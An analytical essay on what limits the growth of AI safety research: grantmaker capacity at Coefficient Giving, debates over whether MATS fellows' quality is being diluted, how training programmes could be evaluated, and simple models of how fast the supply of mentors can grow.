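New organisations usually need money, and grantmakers decide whether to give it to them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also calls these people grant investigators. The most widely repeated evidence that they are scarce comes from Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), which he wrote while on the organisation's technical AI safety team to encourage people to apply. He reports that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled in a year, and the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

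Other people now cite this passage as evidence about the field, and sometimes misattribute it. *How to Actually Spend Billions on AI Safety* (2026) credits it to Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker. Either way, the figures and the judgement of value come from Coefficient's own staff.

If the value per dollar really stayed the same, the team at $40 million had been limited by the time it had to find good projects, not by a shortage of them. Mendel says he spends most of his time encouraging better proposals, and gives the example of Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically verifying software. They told him they would probably not have been so ambitious without the grant.

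A colleague at Coefficient added that, without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well than Mendel did. This is direct evidence of what one more evaluator contributes, although the colleague was also recruiting and may have overstated it.

The tripling is less conclusive than it sounds, partly because Mendel's team had only three grant investigators at the end of 2025. Funding and the number of good proposals may also have grown at the same time as the team. The grantmakers themselves judged that the grants were as valuable as before, and they mostly did so too early to know how the research would turn out.

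Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. These newer figures cover a wider portfolio than Mendel's, so the two aren't comparable. Coefficient still names staff time as the main limit on its impact.

But part of the recent increase came from changes in how Coefficient works. It shortened its investigations and now typically requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. It also made bigger grants, and approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. One evaluator can therefore direct far more money than before, though how much this lowers the quality of decisions is unknown.

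In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), the head of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams made the stronger claim that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hired one fewer, that money would usually be delayed by a year. Coefficient was trying to hire more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists at the time, and extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

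A reader objected that he could immediately name five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. He had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks people to investigate for a month or two and then directs millions of dollars on their advice. He asked why Coefficient needs so many specialists if this approach works.

The team leader replied that an organisation might want money from other funders, or might spend more money usefully but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Other organisations were waiting until someone had time to look at them. The new staff would also spend most of their time deciding what the field lacked and finding people to start it, which takes much longer than answering applications.

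The reply explains why Coefficient wants more staff, but the objection still partly applies to grants for well-known organisations. Part-time evaluators could handle many of those grants. One critic of Coefficient had suggested about ten suitable grantmakers, and reported that many of them didn't want to leave research but would be interested in distributing money on the side.

Supervision also limits hiring at Coefficient. The team leader wrote that Coefficient could hire generalist grantmakers straight from university, but only a limited number before it needed more experienced managers. Mendel wants technical grantmakers who could succeed as researchers, so each one he hires might otherwise have become a mentor or research lead.

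### How to tell which shortage binds

Some of the people who argue for each of these shortages run programmes to relieve it. Kairos and Constellation announced their residency in the same article that called generalists the binding constraint. Kidd declared a conflict of interest as a founder, and Coefficient's staff were recruiting. MATS, whose interviews support the supervision view, trains researchers. These people know their own shortage better than most, but they have less reason to find out whether another is worse.

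A post that is hard to fill isn't necessarily a binding constraint. The test is how much more the field would produce with one more person in that role and everything else unchanged:

Gain from one more unit of X = output with X + 1 − output with X

Suppose mentors could train 200 people a year, funders pay for 150 places and employers have jobs for 100 people who finish. If output is the number of people who get a job in the field, it is 100, the smallest of the three numbers. A mentor who could train two more people would not raise it, and neither would a grant for 30 more places. A founder who opens five junior posts, and has the money and supervisors for them, would raise it by five. If employers had jobs for 180 people instead, output would be 150, and the grant would raise it to 180.

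Fellowship mentoring takes a few hours a week, while a founder or grant evaluator usually works full time. It's therefore fairer to compare the roles per dollar or per hour worked than per person, or to ask in which role a particular person would be most useful.

The answer also depends on where the person works. The table applies the test to a fellowship with spare mentors, a small non-profit with money but too little senior time, and a large company that has limited its headcount.

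| One more | Fellowship | Small non-profit | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor or supervisor | Few extra fellows, but more choice of topics | Room for another junior | Better supervision, but no new posts |
| Research manager | More work from each fellow | Possibly room for another junior | More work from existing staff |
| Founder elsewhere | Jobs for fellows who finish | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
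| Grant evaluator | More funded places | Money it can't use yet | Almost nothing, since it pays for its own research |

The small non-profit can have several shortages at once. Suppose it has money for six juniors but only two senior researchers, each with eight hours a week for supervision, which is enough for one junior. It could take on a third junior by hiring another senior researcher with the same amount of time, a research manager to take over a third of the supervision, or a chief of staff to relieve each senior researcher of four hours of administration a week. The director could truthfully tell an interviewer that she was short of all three, and her best choice would depend on whom she could find and what they cost.

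If the non-profit had money for only two juniors, it could not hire a third even with help from any of these people. It would need both a grant and more senior time, and either alone would achieve little. It is therefore misleading to call grantmakers "a binding constraint on everything else", as *How to Actually Spend Billions on AI Safety* does while also calling for more generalists.

Unused resources can help show which role is scarcest. MATS turned away willing mentors because it had too few places, while Coefficient reported that money was going unspent for lack of staff. Both can be true if there are too few evaluators to direct the money towards more places. In that case, adding an evaluator would at first allow for more fellows than adding a mentor would.

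But this advantage might not last long. In winter 2024–25, MATS's accepted mentors had room for roughly 20 more fellows. At winter 2027 stipend rates and the lower compute budget, those places would cost about $860,000, or less than 3% of the $30 million a new grantmaker might move in a year. Once those places were filled, MATS would have to accept mentors it had rated lower, find new ones or ask its existing mentors to do more.

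## The view that faster growth lowers the quality of researchers

MATS could train more fellows if it accepted mentors it now rates too low to take on, but some people in the field think this would do harm. They argue that experienced researchers have learned to judge which problems matter and which approaches don't work, and that newcomers learn this from them slowly. When newcomers arrive faster than they can learn this judgement, people who have it become a smaller share of the field. Extra mentors and research managers may then worsen the problem by making room for even more newcomers.

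Much of the public argument took place in November 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. One commenter compared the danger of fast growth to "Eternal September". Regulars on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to teach their customs to a batch of new students every September. From 1993, commercial internet providers brought in newcomers all year, and the regulars could no longer keep up.

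### How growth could dilute judgement

A simple model shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose a newcomer needs T years to absorb the field's judgement, nobody leaves, and the field grows by a fraction g each year. The share of people who have been in the field for at least T years is then:

Experienced share = 1 / (1 + g)^T

The table uses an assumed T of three years. The lowest growth rate is Kidd's estimate for deployed research talent, and the other two are the rates needed to reach his goal of 10- to 100-fold growth in eight years.

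| Annual growth | Experienced share | Newcomers per experienced person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 1.0 |
| 33% | 43% | 1.4 |
| 78% | 18% | 4.6 |

Three years is only a guess, and time in the field doesn't guarantee good judgement. Some people arrive with it from elsewhere. But if good judgement takes years to learn, a field that grows by 78% a year soon consists mostly of people who are still learning it.

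Better reading lists would be of limited help. Kidd himself has written that producing a researcher often requires apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer", in which mentors pass on things they can't easily write down.

Extra mentors make the problem worse if they have learned only part of this knowledge. Suppose each generation of mentors passes on 80% of what it knows and learns nothing new. After three generations, about half is left. In a slow-growing field this might take decades, and the original researchers would be around to correct mistakes. In a fast-growing one, somebody can be a fellow one year and a mentor the next. Under the earlier formula for mentoring capacity, that person would count as another mentor and allow for more trainees, however much or little that person had learned.

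Real mentors also learn from their own research, so the loss needn't be this steep. Kidd's example in the LessWrong discussion is Neel Nanda, who had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd could tell, not much mentoring experience when Kidd first approached him about mentoring for MATS. Kidd now considers him one of the most influential mentors in the field. This is one success picked in hindsight, but a rule that only established researchers may mentor would have excluded him.

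### Whether selection can protect quality

Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. If outreach attracts weak candidates, grantmakers and selective programmes can turn them down, forums can moderate their posts, and funders can slow the field's growth as a last resort. Most smart people work outside AI safety, so growth might raise the average quality of researchers. If the average fell, he would still expect the larger field to achieve more in total. For example, a field that doubled in size while its average researcher became 30% less productive would produce 40% more.

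That calculation assumes that newcomers don't make anyone else less productive, but critics dispute this. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that the people a field tries to filter out will try to get in anyway, because they think they deserve its money and jobs. They learn to look good to whoever is selecting, which makes every method of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, organised groups try to worsen the field's judgement so that they can get in. Habryka saw something similar at elite universities, where people who would not have been admitted decades ago press for lower admission standards and easier grades.

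Kidd replied that his experience selecting people at MATS and elsewhere had been different. He didn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants to lower the bar, though he conceded that such pressure might come with time.

The commenter who brought up Eternal September also argued that selection takes time from highly skilled people, and that programmes that have to filter more aggressively will overlook more good candidates. The commenter added that newcomers learn from their peers, so if local groups fill with weaker members, promising people will develop less before they apply to a selective programme.

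Another professional field-builder thought the growth might be necessary even if it made people harder to trust, and pointed out that investment banks and consulting firms seem to manage despite attracting many applicants who game the process. The commenter admitted that this comparison may be too optimistic, because alignment has worse feedback. A trading firm learns fairly quickly whether a new hire makes money, whereas an alignment researcher can look productive for years while working on something useless.

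### The dispute over MATS fellows

MATS is the main test case because it has grown so much. Kidd said that its bar had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished by this, and thought it was obvious that the median fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Recent fellows might be better at machine learning, but he thought they contributed less to the field than fellows in the early cohorts.

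In reply, Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate. He also said that job placements, mentors' ratings of fellows, and fellows' scores on CodeSignal, a test of general programming ability, had consistently increased, though he had no plots prepared. From his own experience, he thought Habryka's claim about half the fellows was wrong. But he agreed that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow probably spends much more time on experiments than on reading about strategy. MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had engaged with them.

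Habryka rejected the acceptance rate as evidence. He worried that a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at getting into prestigious programmes, and a rise in applicants would be consistent with that. He found mentors' ratings more interesting, but guessed that they had risen because more mentors now wanted people with machine learning skills and MATS had learned to supply them. He wondered whether MATS had each mentor's ratings over time. If the same mentors rated later fellows higher, a change in the mix of mentors couldn't explain the increase.

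Kidd called this reading "basically correct". He said more and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research, usually in machine learning, and he considered that an advantage. Many of the technical mentors Habryka respected also seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting those who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk.

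A researcher who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought the later cohort had some excellent people but was no stronger overall, and perhaps slightly weaker. The researcher found more very impressive people in the 2023 cohort, but also more very incompetent ones. Some 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. The researcher also recalled that fellows had to take an online course in the basics of AI safety before the 2023 programme, but not before the 2025 one.

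If this impression is right, the cohorts became more uniform, which could matter more than a small change in the average. As an invented example, suppose fellows' ability follows a bell curve and an outstanding fellow scores above 3 on some scale. A cohort of 60 with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would contain between one and two outstanding fellows. A cohort of 120 with a higher average, 0.5, but a standard deviation of 1 would contain fewer than one. People who select for these programmes expect a few participants to matter most. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants guessed that, in a cohort of 15 at ML4Good, the best three often have more impact than the other 12 combined.

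### Skill in execution and understanding of the problem

Kidd and Habryka could both be right about the trend, because they measure different things. Coding scores and most mentors' ratings mainly measure how well someone can carry out research. Habryka cares more about whether people understand why AI might be dangerous and which work would reduce the danger.

A programme that selects for either coding ability or understanding doesn't automatically get the other. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If applicants' coding ability followed the same bell curve in both years, and MATS chose the best coders, the average fellow's coding ability would have risen by about one standard deviation. If understanding is weakly correlated with coding ability, at 0.2, the average fellow's understanding would have risen by only about a fifth of a standard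 deviation.

The applicants have also changed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a roughly 20-fold rise in applications to MATS over three years, as safety research became popular in ordinary computer science departments. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that people who had been interested in safety for years had mostly applied to the early cohorts, leaving fewer of them in later ones. If the average applicant's understanding fell by half a standard deviation over the same period, the average fellow's understanding would have fallen by about 0.3 standard deviations, even while coding ability rose.

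MATS began using CodeSignal for its winter 2023–24 cohort, when 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants who took the test. Scores have risen since then partly because MATS uses the test to choose fellows, and the rise is little evidence about qualities the test doesn't measure.

Whether a fellow needs to understand the whole problem depends on her work. Some people in a related discussion argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that someone can build excellent tools for alignment research without believing that AI could kill everyone. On this view, weak understanding does little damage as long as a few people with good judgement choose the projects.

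The reply was that a fellowship can't tell its former fellows where to work, so where they go after the programme depends on their motivation. Someone who mostly enjoys hard technical problems will find better-paid ones at a company that is making AI more powerful. A fellow who can't judge whether an agenda is useful also has to defer to a mentor, so if many mentors make the same mistake, their fellows will repeat it. Another commenter gave the example of interpretability, one branch of which at one point accounted for between a third and a half of MATS projects. The commenter thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that branch. MATS did change course, so in that case someone judged correctly.

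The closed-book test that the two-time fellow proposed would measure understanding more directly. Fellows would explain, without internet access, why training an AI might lead it to seek power or give it unpredictable preferences. One critic thought applicants could easily prepare for these questions. Such preparation would be a serious problem if the test were used for admissions, but less of one if MATS gave it anonymously at the end of each cohort to see whether understanding was falling.

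One MATS mentor judged technical researchers less by their concern about existential risk than by their desire to understand deeply how intelligence works. To this mentor, most projects at the most recent poster session looked shallow. The mentor accepted that three months is too short to finish deep scientific work, but few projects even seemed to be heading that way. The mentor blamed incentives, since fellows gain most from projects that employers can easily assess, even if their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. For the latest cohort, the mentor had chosen people who would be happy to spend it thinking.

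### The mentors MATS dropped

A programme's choice of mentors can also weaken its judgement. A commenter whom Kidd called Jeremy claimed that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment, and replaced them with many who worked on easy, useless ones. Jeremy thought that people easily overestimate the benefits of training others, because trainees tend to drift from the hardest problem to easier ones.

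Kidd explained that the complaint concerned two mentors. He thought both did important research and called the decision tough. MATS had taken advice from the selection committee, which included experts in their field, and had considered feedback from past fellows. Both mentors already had a lot of support from another programme, now called Principles of Intelligence, and one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. Kidd had offered to help both with hiring.

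Jeremy confirmed that these were the cases he meant, said he didn't know the details, and added a note to his original comment calling it low-effort criticism. He also described MATS as the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. He still objected to Kidd's reliance on a committee. He believes most of the field has the wrong priorities, so a committee of its experts will have them too, and he thinks MATS should answer for the research it supports.

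Two mentors are too few to establish a trend. But another commenter counted about six mentors in an early cohort who worked on the basic theory of how agents behave. The same commenter counted only two among the five mentors in a recent track on agency, although MATS had far more mentors in total by then. The count was rough and depends on whose work one considers basic.

Kidd sees growth as a remedy for this kind of narrowing. MATS deliberately picks some mentors for diversity, and he expects a larger, more varied field to be less likely to fixate on a few popular agendas. He also believes that the number of fellows strongly inclined to be Connectors, who link theory to experiment, has generally risen, even though their share of each cohort seems to have fallen since 2022.

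### Fellows' ratings and later jobs

MATS's most detailed published ratings come from its winter 2023–24 cohort, when it asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could achieve within a year. Mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from a safety team, and 16% could start a new organisation. When asked how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue, they gave an average rating of 8.1 out of 10.

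The fellows also rated their own progress on ten-point scales. They reported gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge and 1.53 in technical skill, but only 1.35 in research taste and 1.25 in explaining how their research would reduce the risk. The differences are small and self-reported, but they fit the complaint that fellowships teach execution better than judgement. The evidence on newer cohorts is mostly Kidd's statement that mentors' ratings have kept rising.

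Kidd said that about 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, including 22% at for-profit companies. About 10% have founded something, and about 2% work on making AI more capable at leading AI companies. He gave the last figure to a commenter who had spent two years helping to recruit people into alignment research. The clearest effect the commenter could identify was that one person had left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

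High placement rates don't settle the argument about dilution, because an employer that wants engineers will hire skilled ones whether or not they understand the larger problem. Some critics also doubt that safety work inside AI companies does much good, so they wouldn't count everyone in the 80% as a success.

These figures also don't show what mentoring adds. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. All 17 score applicants numerically, reject most of them and have their contact details, so they could make such a comparison.

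A programme that selects well can have impressive results while teaching very little. Suppose it admits 100 people, of whom 70 would have found safety jobs anyway, and 80 end up in one. Its placement rate is 80%, but only 10 people have safety jobs because of it. Suppose a later, more selective cohort of the same size includes 78 people who would have found safety jobs anyway, and 82 end up in one. The placement rate has risen to 82%, but the programme's effect has fallen from 10 people to four. Even those four may not be a gain for the field, because their employers might otherwise have hired people who were just as good.

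In a survey of MATS alumni, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters objects that MATS combined the two answers and that only 46% of alumni responded. She also notes that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field by another route. A member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that surveys and conversations with people now working on AI risk point to large and predictable effects from past programmes. But this evidence doesn't show how many others went through the same programmes and left the field.

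Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be about equally able, so the programme would account for most of any gap in their later careers. The ratings seem noisy enough for this to work. She cites data collected by the user LawrenceC on how a senior researcher's opinions of 60 junior safety researchers changed over time. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37. The researcher had at first considered one of the two strongest performers only somewhat above average and the other below average.

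If those changes follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, someone who starts one point ahead of another person has about a 70% chance of still being ahead later, and someone who starts half a point ahead has about a 60% chance. Selection therefore helps overall but is of little use in deciding who deserves the last few places in a programme.

One programme is usually too small for such a study, so Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool several. The method also measures the benefit only to borderline applicants, and a programme may help its best fellows much more or much less. To test for dilution, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for early and late cohorts and see whether the benefit had shrunk.

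Kidd was reluctant to go further and admit a cohort partly by lottery. He thinks that AI may match human abilities within a few years, that weaker fellows would waste top mentors' time, and that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her method avoids all these problems because it uses decisions programmes have already made.

### Evidence from other sciences

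The best causal evidence on whether the quality of senior researchers matters comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities, which began in 1933. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts, with losses ranging from none in some departments to more than half in others. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) uses these dismissals to study how the quality of professors affects PhD students in mathematics. Normally the best students choose the best departments, which makes it hard to tell what the professors contribute. The dismissals changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to their students' talent, so Waldinger could compare how students' results changed in departments that lost eminent professors and in departments that did not.

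He found that when the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become full professors, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all during their careers.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, 2020) used data on nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared the students of mentors who later won a major prize with the students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won one. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. This is weaker causal evidence than Waldinger's, because unusually perceptive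 students may have recognised the better mentors before they won prizes.

Both studies support one part of the dilution argument, that trainees do worse under weaker seniors, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a fellowship. Doctoral students spend years with their department, and the earlier comparison estimated nearly 300 hours of meetings for a modern American PhD and 12 for a fellowship. If the effect grew in proportion to those hours, Waldinger's 13 points would shrink to about half a point. The effect is probably larger than that, since a mentor's early advice on which problem to choose may matter more than later meetings, and most MATS fellows stay on for the extension. Alignment researchers also disagree about what would count as progress, whereas mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, so an alignment mentor who is eminent by the usual measures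 may still teach the wrong priorities.

Ma and colleagues also found that the students who did best worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Fellows, by contrast, often spend their three months on a project their mentor proposed. This may be the quickest way to learn how to carry out research, but it gives them less practice at finding their own questions, and the extension may be the first time they try.

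Neither study compares a weaker mentor with no mentor at all, which is the choice many rejected applicants face. A fellow who would otherwise have worked alone still gains from a lower-rated mentor, even if she gets only half the benefit an established one would give her. The field gains too, unless she takes up senior researchers' time that someone else would have used better, or teaches the next cohort before she has learned enough.

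## How quickly mentoring and management capacity can grow

A programme that wants more fellows without accepting weaker mentors has to wait until the field has more good mentors. The length of that wait has mattered more since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and some of that money may go to AI safety. If the money arrives in 2027 and new mentors take until 2031 to train, donors will have to hold much of it back or spend it on something else.

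### The money that may arrive

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day 17% higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). All seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL values these pledges at $112 billion at the listing price. That is roughly triple the $37.8 billion that Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported for the same pledges earlier in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The pledges' value would fall with the share price.

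The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its 5,300 employees may also give a lot, partly because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports a $2 billion expense in the company's accounts for matching shares that staff donated in August 2026 alone.

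Most of this money can't reach a fellowship quickly, because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days after setting up a plan before they can sell. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, one of the larger releases, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. That means mid-May at the latest, only weeks before a summer fellowship would start.

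Very little is known about how much of this money will go to alignment research. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for donations, and at least one founder plans to give to a US savings programme for children. Transformer expects effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, to have a large influence on where the money goes. AI safety is one of its main causes, but that includes much besides alignment. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has noted that its employees could become major donors to non-profits that review AI companies' safety claims. Money for those reviews would do little to train alignment researchers.

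Suppose the founders give their $112 billion evenly over 20 years, or $5.6 billion a year. If 1% goes to alignment research and a tenth of that alignment money pays for fellowship places at $67,200 each, it would fund about 83 places a year. Raising alignment's share to 10% would fund about 830. If each mentor takes two fellows a year, the field would need about 40 to 420 more mentors, which is too wide a range to plan around.

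### A model of growth from within

Suppose the field trains all its own mentors. Next year's mentors are then this year's, less those who leave, plus the former fellows who are now ready to mentor:

M(t+1) = (1 − q) × M(t) + c × f × M(t+1 − D)

Here M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, q is the share who leave each year, and f is the number of fellows each mentor takes per year. A share c of fellows become mentors D years after their fellowship. The people who start mentoring in year t+1 were therefore fellows in year t+1 − D, when there were M(t+1 − D) mentors.

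If the number of mentors grows steadily, it is multiplied by the same factor G every year. Dividing the equation by M(t) then gives:

G = (1 − q) + c × f / G^(D − 1)

The growth rate is G − 1. Nobody has measured these inputs for alignment research, so the values are illustrative. In this example, each mentor takes two fellows a year, 10% of mentors leave each year, and 15% of fellows become mentors after four years. Two fellows a year is realistic for MATS, where mentors averaged 1.2 fellows per cohort in summer 2026. At that rate, a mentor would take 1.2 fellows a year by joining one of the year's three cohorts, or 3.6 by joining all three.

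The equation holds when G is about 1.116, which means growth of about 12% a year. At that rate, a field with 100 mentors today had about 72 three years ago. Those 72 mentored 144 fellows, of whom 15%, or about 22, will become mentors next year. Ten of the current mentors will leave by then, so the field will have 100 − 10 + 22 = 112.

| Fellows who become mentors | Delay | Mentors leaving each year | Growth per year | Time to double |
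|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 years | 10% | 12% | 6.3 years |
| 15% | 2 years | 10% | 16% | 4.7 years |
| 30% | 4 years | 10% | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 15% | 4 years | 5% | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 15% | 4 years | 20% | 6% | 13 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 10% | 0% | Never |

Doubling the share of fellows who become mentors does more for long-run growth than halving the delay before they start mentoring. A programme could try to raise that share by choosing fellows who want to supervise others, or by letting fellows help to mentor during the extension. But with a four-year delay, a change that starts with the 2027 fellows adds no mentors until 2031, while shortening the delay helps sooner.

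Because the model multiplies c and f, doubling the number of fellows per mentor raises growth as much as doubling the share who become mentors. But if fellows who get half as much attention are only half as likely to become good mentors, this dilution cancels the gain and growth stays at 12%. The larger cohorts would still produce more junior researchers, who would all need supervisors.

Anthropic's listing could increase departures, since many mentors work there and some will soon be able to retire. If the share of mentors leaving each year rose from 10% to 20%, growth would fall by half. There's no evidence yet that this will happen, and someone who leaves a company may have more time to mentor.

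Kidd estimates that the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year. If the number of mentors grew by only 12% a year, the number of researchers per mentor would double in about six years.

### Recruiting mentors who are already trained

MATS's list of mentors has grown much faster than the model allows. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists seven mentors and its *Summer 2026* lists 100, growth of about 94% a year. The number of fellows grew by 40% a year over the same period.

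Training alone could hardly have produced this growth. With a two-year delay and two fellows per mentor, the model gives 94% growth only if every fellow becomes a mentor. With a four-year delay, it would take almost four new mentors per fellow. MATS must therefore have recruited most of its new mentors from researchers already working at AI companies, non-profits, universities and government bodies. Some had probably mentored elsewhere, so the field gained fewer mentors than MATS did.

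Recruitment can outpace training only while there are suitable people left to recruit. Suppose 500 researchers could mentor well, that pool grows by 12% a year, and MATS already has 100 of them. If MATS's mentor list kept growing by 94% a year, it would include the whole pool in less than three years. With a starting pool of 1,000, this would take just over four years. After that, the list could grow only as fast as the field trained new mentors or brought them in from outside.

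Nobody knows how large this group is. MATS has been turning down most people who apply to mentor, so it could keep adding mentors for a while by accepting applicants it now rejects. A rising number of mentors therefore wouldn't show that the field still had plenty of good ones.

### From fellow to mentor

A few former MATS fellows have become mentors within about three years. Nina Panickssery was a fellow under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023. According to MATS, she then did research at Anthropic and has mentored several cohorts at SPAR and MATS. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in winter 2023–24, has mentored at LASR, a research programme in London, and now leads a team at the AI Security Institute. Three years is an upper limit, because it counts up to autumn 2026 and both must have started mentoring before then.

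Marius Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow in winter 2022–23. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, with a deadline in January, it described him as an "alum and mentor", so he also took at most about three years to become a mentor. He went on to lead Apollo Research, which he says almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. His three years came on top of a PhD in machine learning, so the delay is presumably longer for a fellow who arrives straight from an undergraduate degree.

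These are also some of MATS's best-known successes. Others took different routes. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in summer 2022, started a PhD after the programme and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Thomas Larsen, from the same cohort, founded an AI policy group, then became a researcher at a forecasting organisation and a guest manager of a grantmaking fund. In the model, Larsen counts towards c only if he also mentors alignment researchers, though his other work may well be valuable.

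MATS's home page profiles 13 former fellows. Two of the profiles, Panickssery's and Bloom's, mention mentoring, and counting Hobbhahn, three of the 13 (23%) have become mentors. That is above the 15% in the example, but MATS chose these people because they had done well, so a typical fellow is probably less likely to become a mentor. However, some of the other ten may mentor without their profiles mentioning it, so the true share could be above or below 15%.

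A MATS survey of 123 former fellows, conducted in the third quarter of 2025, gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a research record. Of the 33 respondents whose most recent cohort was summer 2025 or its extension, 18% had a paper at a top conference, compared with 43% of the 23 from summer 2024 or its extension. These groups are small, and successful fellows were probably more likely to reply. Still, most respondents didn't have such a paper a year after the programme, and somebody with no publications is unlikely to attract fellows of their own. A typical delay of two years before fellows become mentors therefore looks too short.

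MATS is well placed to replace these guesses with data. It had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and 15% of them would be 67 people. It could publish how many of the 446 have mentored in any fellowship, when they first did so and how the fellows they mentored rated them. Those dates would give D directly, and the share of the earliest cohorts who have mentored would give a reasonable estimate of c.

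### Remedies from fastest to slowest

Programmes can add capacity in several ways without training new mentors from scratch. The times in the table are rough estimates based on programme calendars and the cases above.

| Remedy | Time until it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for more places | About 4 to 6 months | Spare time of mentors already accepted |
| Freeing company staff to mentor | About 4 to 6 months after the employer agrees | Employers' willingness |
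| Hiring research managers | About 6 to 12 months | Adds perhaps 10% to 25%, once |
| Drawing in academics and senior engineers | 1 to 2 years | Knowledge of alignment |
| Growing new research leads | 3 to 5 years or more | Current mentors' time, and drop-outs |

Adding fellowship places helps quickly because the mentors and applicants are already available. MATS needs about four months between its application deadline and the start of a cohort, but it could use a late grant faster by taking people from its waiting list. With the change to three fellowships a year, donors also never have to wait long for the next cohort. But in winter 2024–25, the mentors MATS had accepted could probably have taken only about 20 more fellows. Once accepted mentors can't take any more fellows, the programme has to lower its bar for mentors or use another remedy.

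Company researchers could add much more mentoring capacity if their employers let them. They already know how to do the research, and some already pitch projects to MATS fellows in the megastream at a session Anthropic runs. If 100 more company researchers each gave three hours a week for 12 weeks, they could mentor 200 fellows for 1.5 hours a week each. That comes to 3,600 hours, or less than two full-time jobs for a year. The companies would lose more than those hours, because interruptions slow research and the best mentors tend to be the people whose time their employers value most.

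Donations do little to overcome this obstacle, because a company worth $1.5 trillion doesn't need a grant to cover 36 hours of a researcher's time. It might agree to provide the time if its own staff asked, if it had promised regulators it would, or if mentoring helped it recruit good fellows. Mentoring by company staff also gives the companies more influence over which questions newcomers learn to care about. That would worry critics who think safety work inside AI companies does little good.

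Research managers take somewhat longer. A programme has to advertise and hire, and a new manager probably has to work through one cohort before becoming fully useful. The earlier estimate, based on what MATS mentors reported in winter 2023–24, was that managers could make room for 10% to 25% more trainees. In the model, that equals about one to two years of growth at 12%. The gain happens only once, because after every mentor has a manager, capacity grows at the old rate again, though from a higher level.

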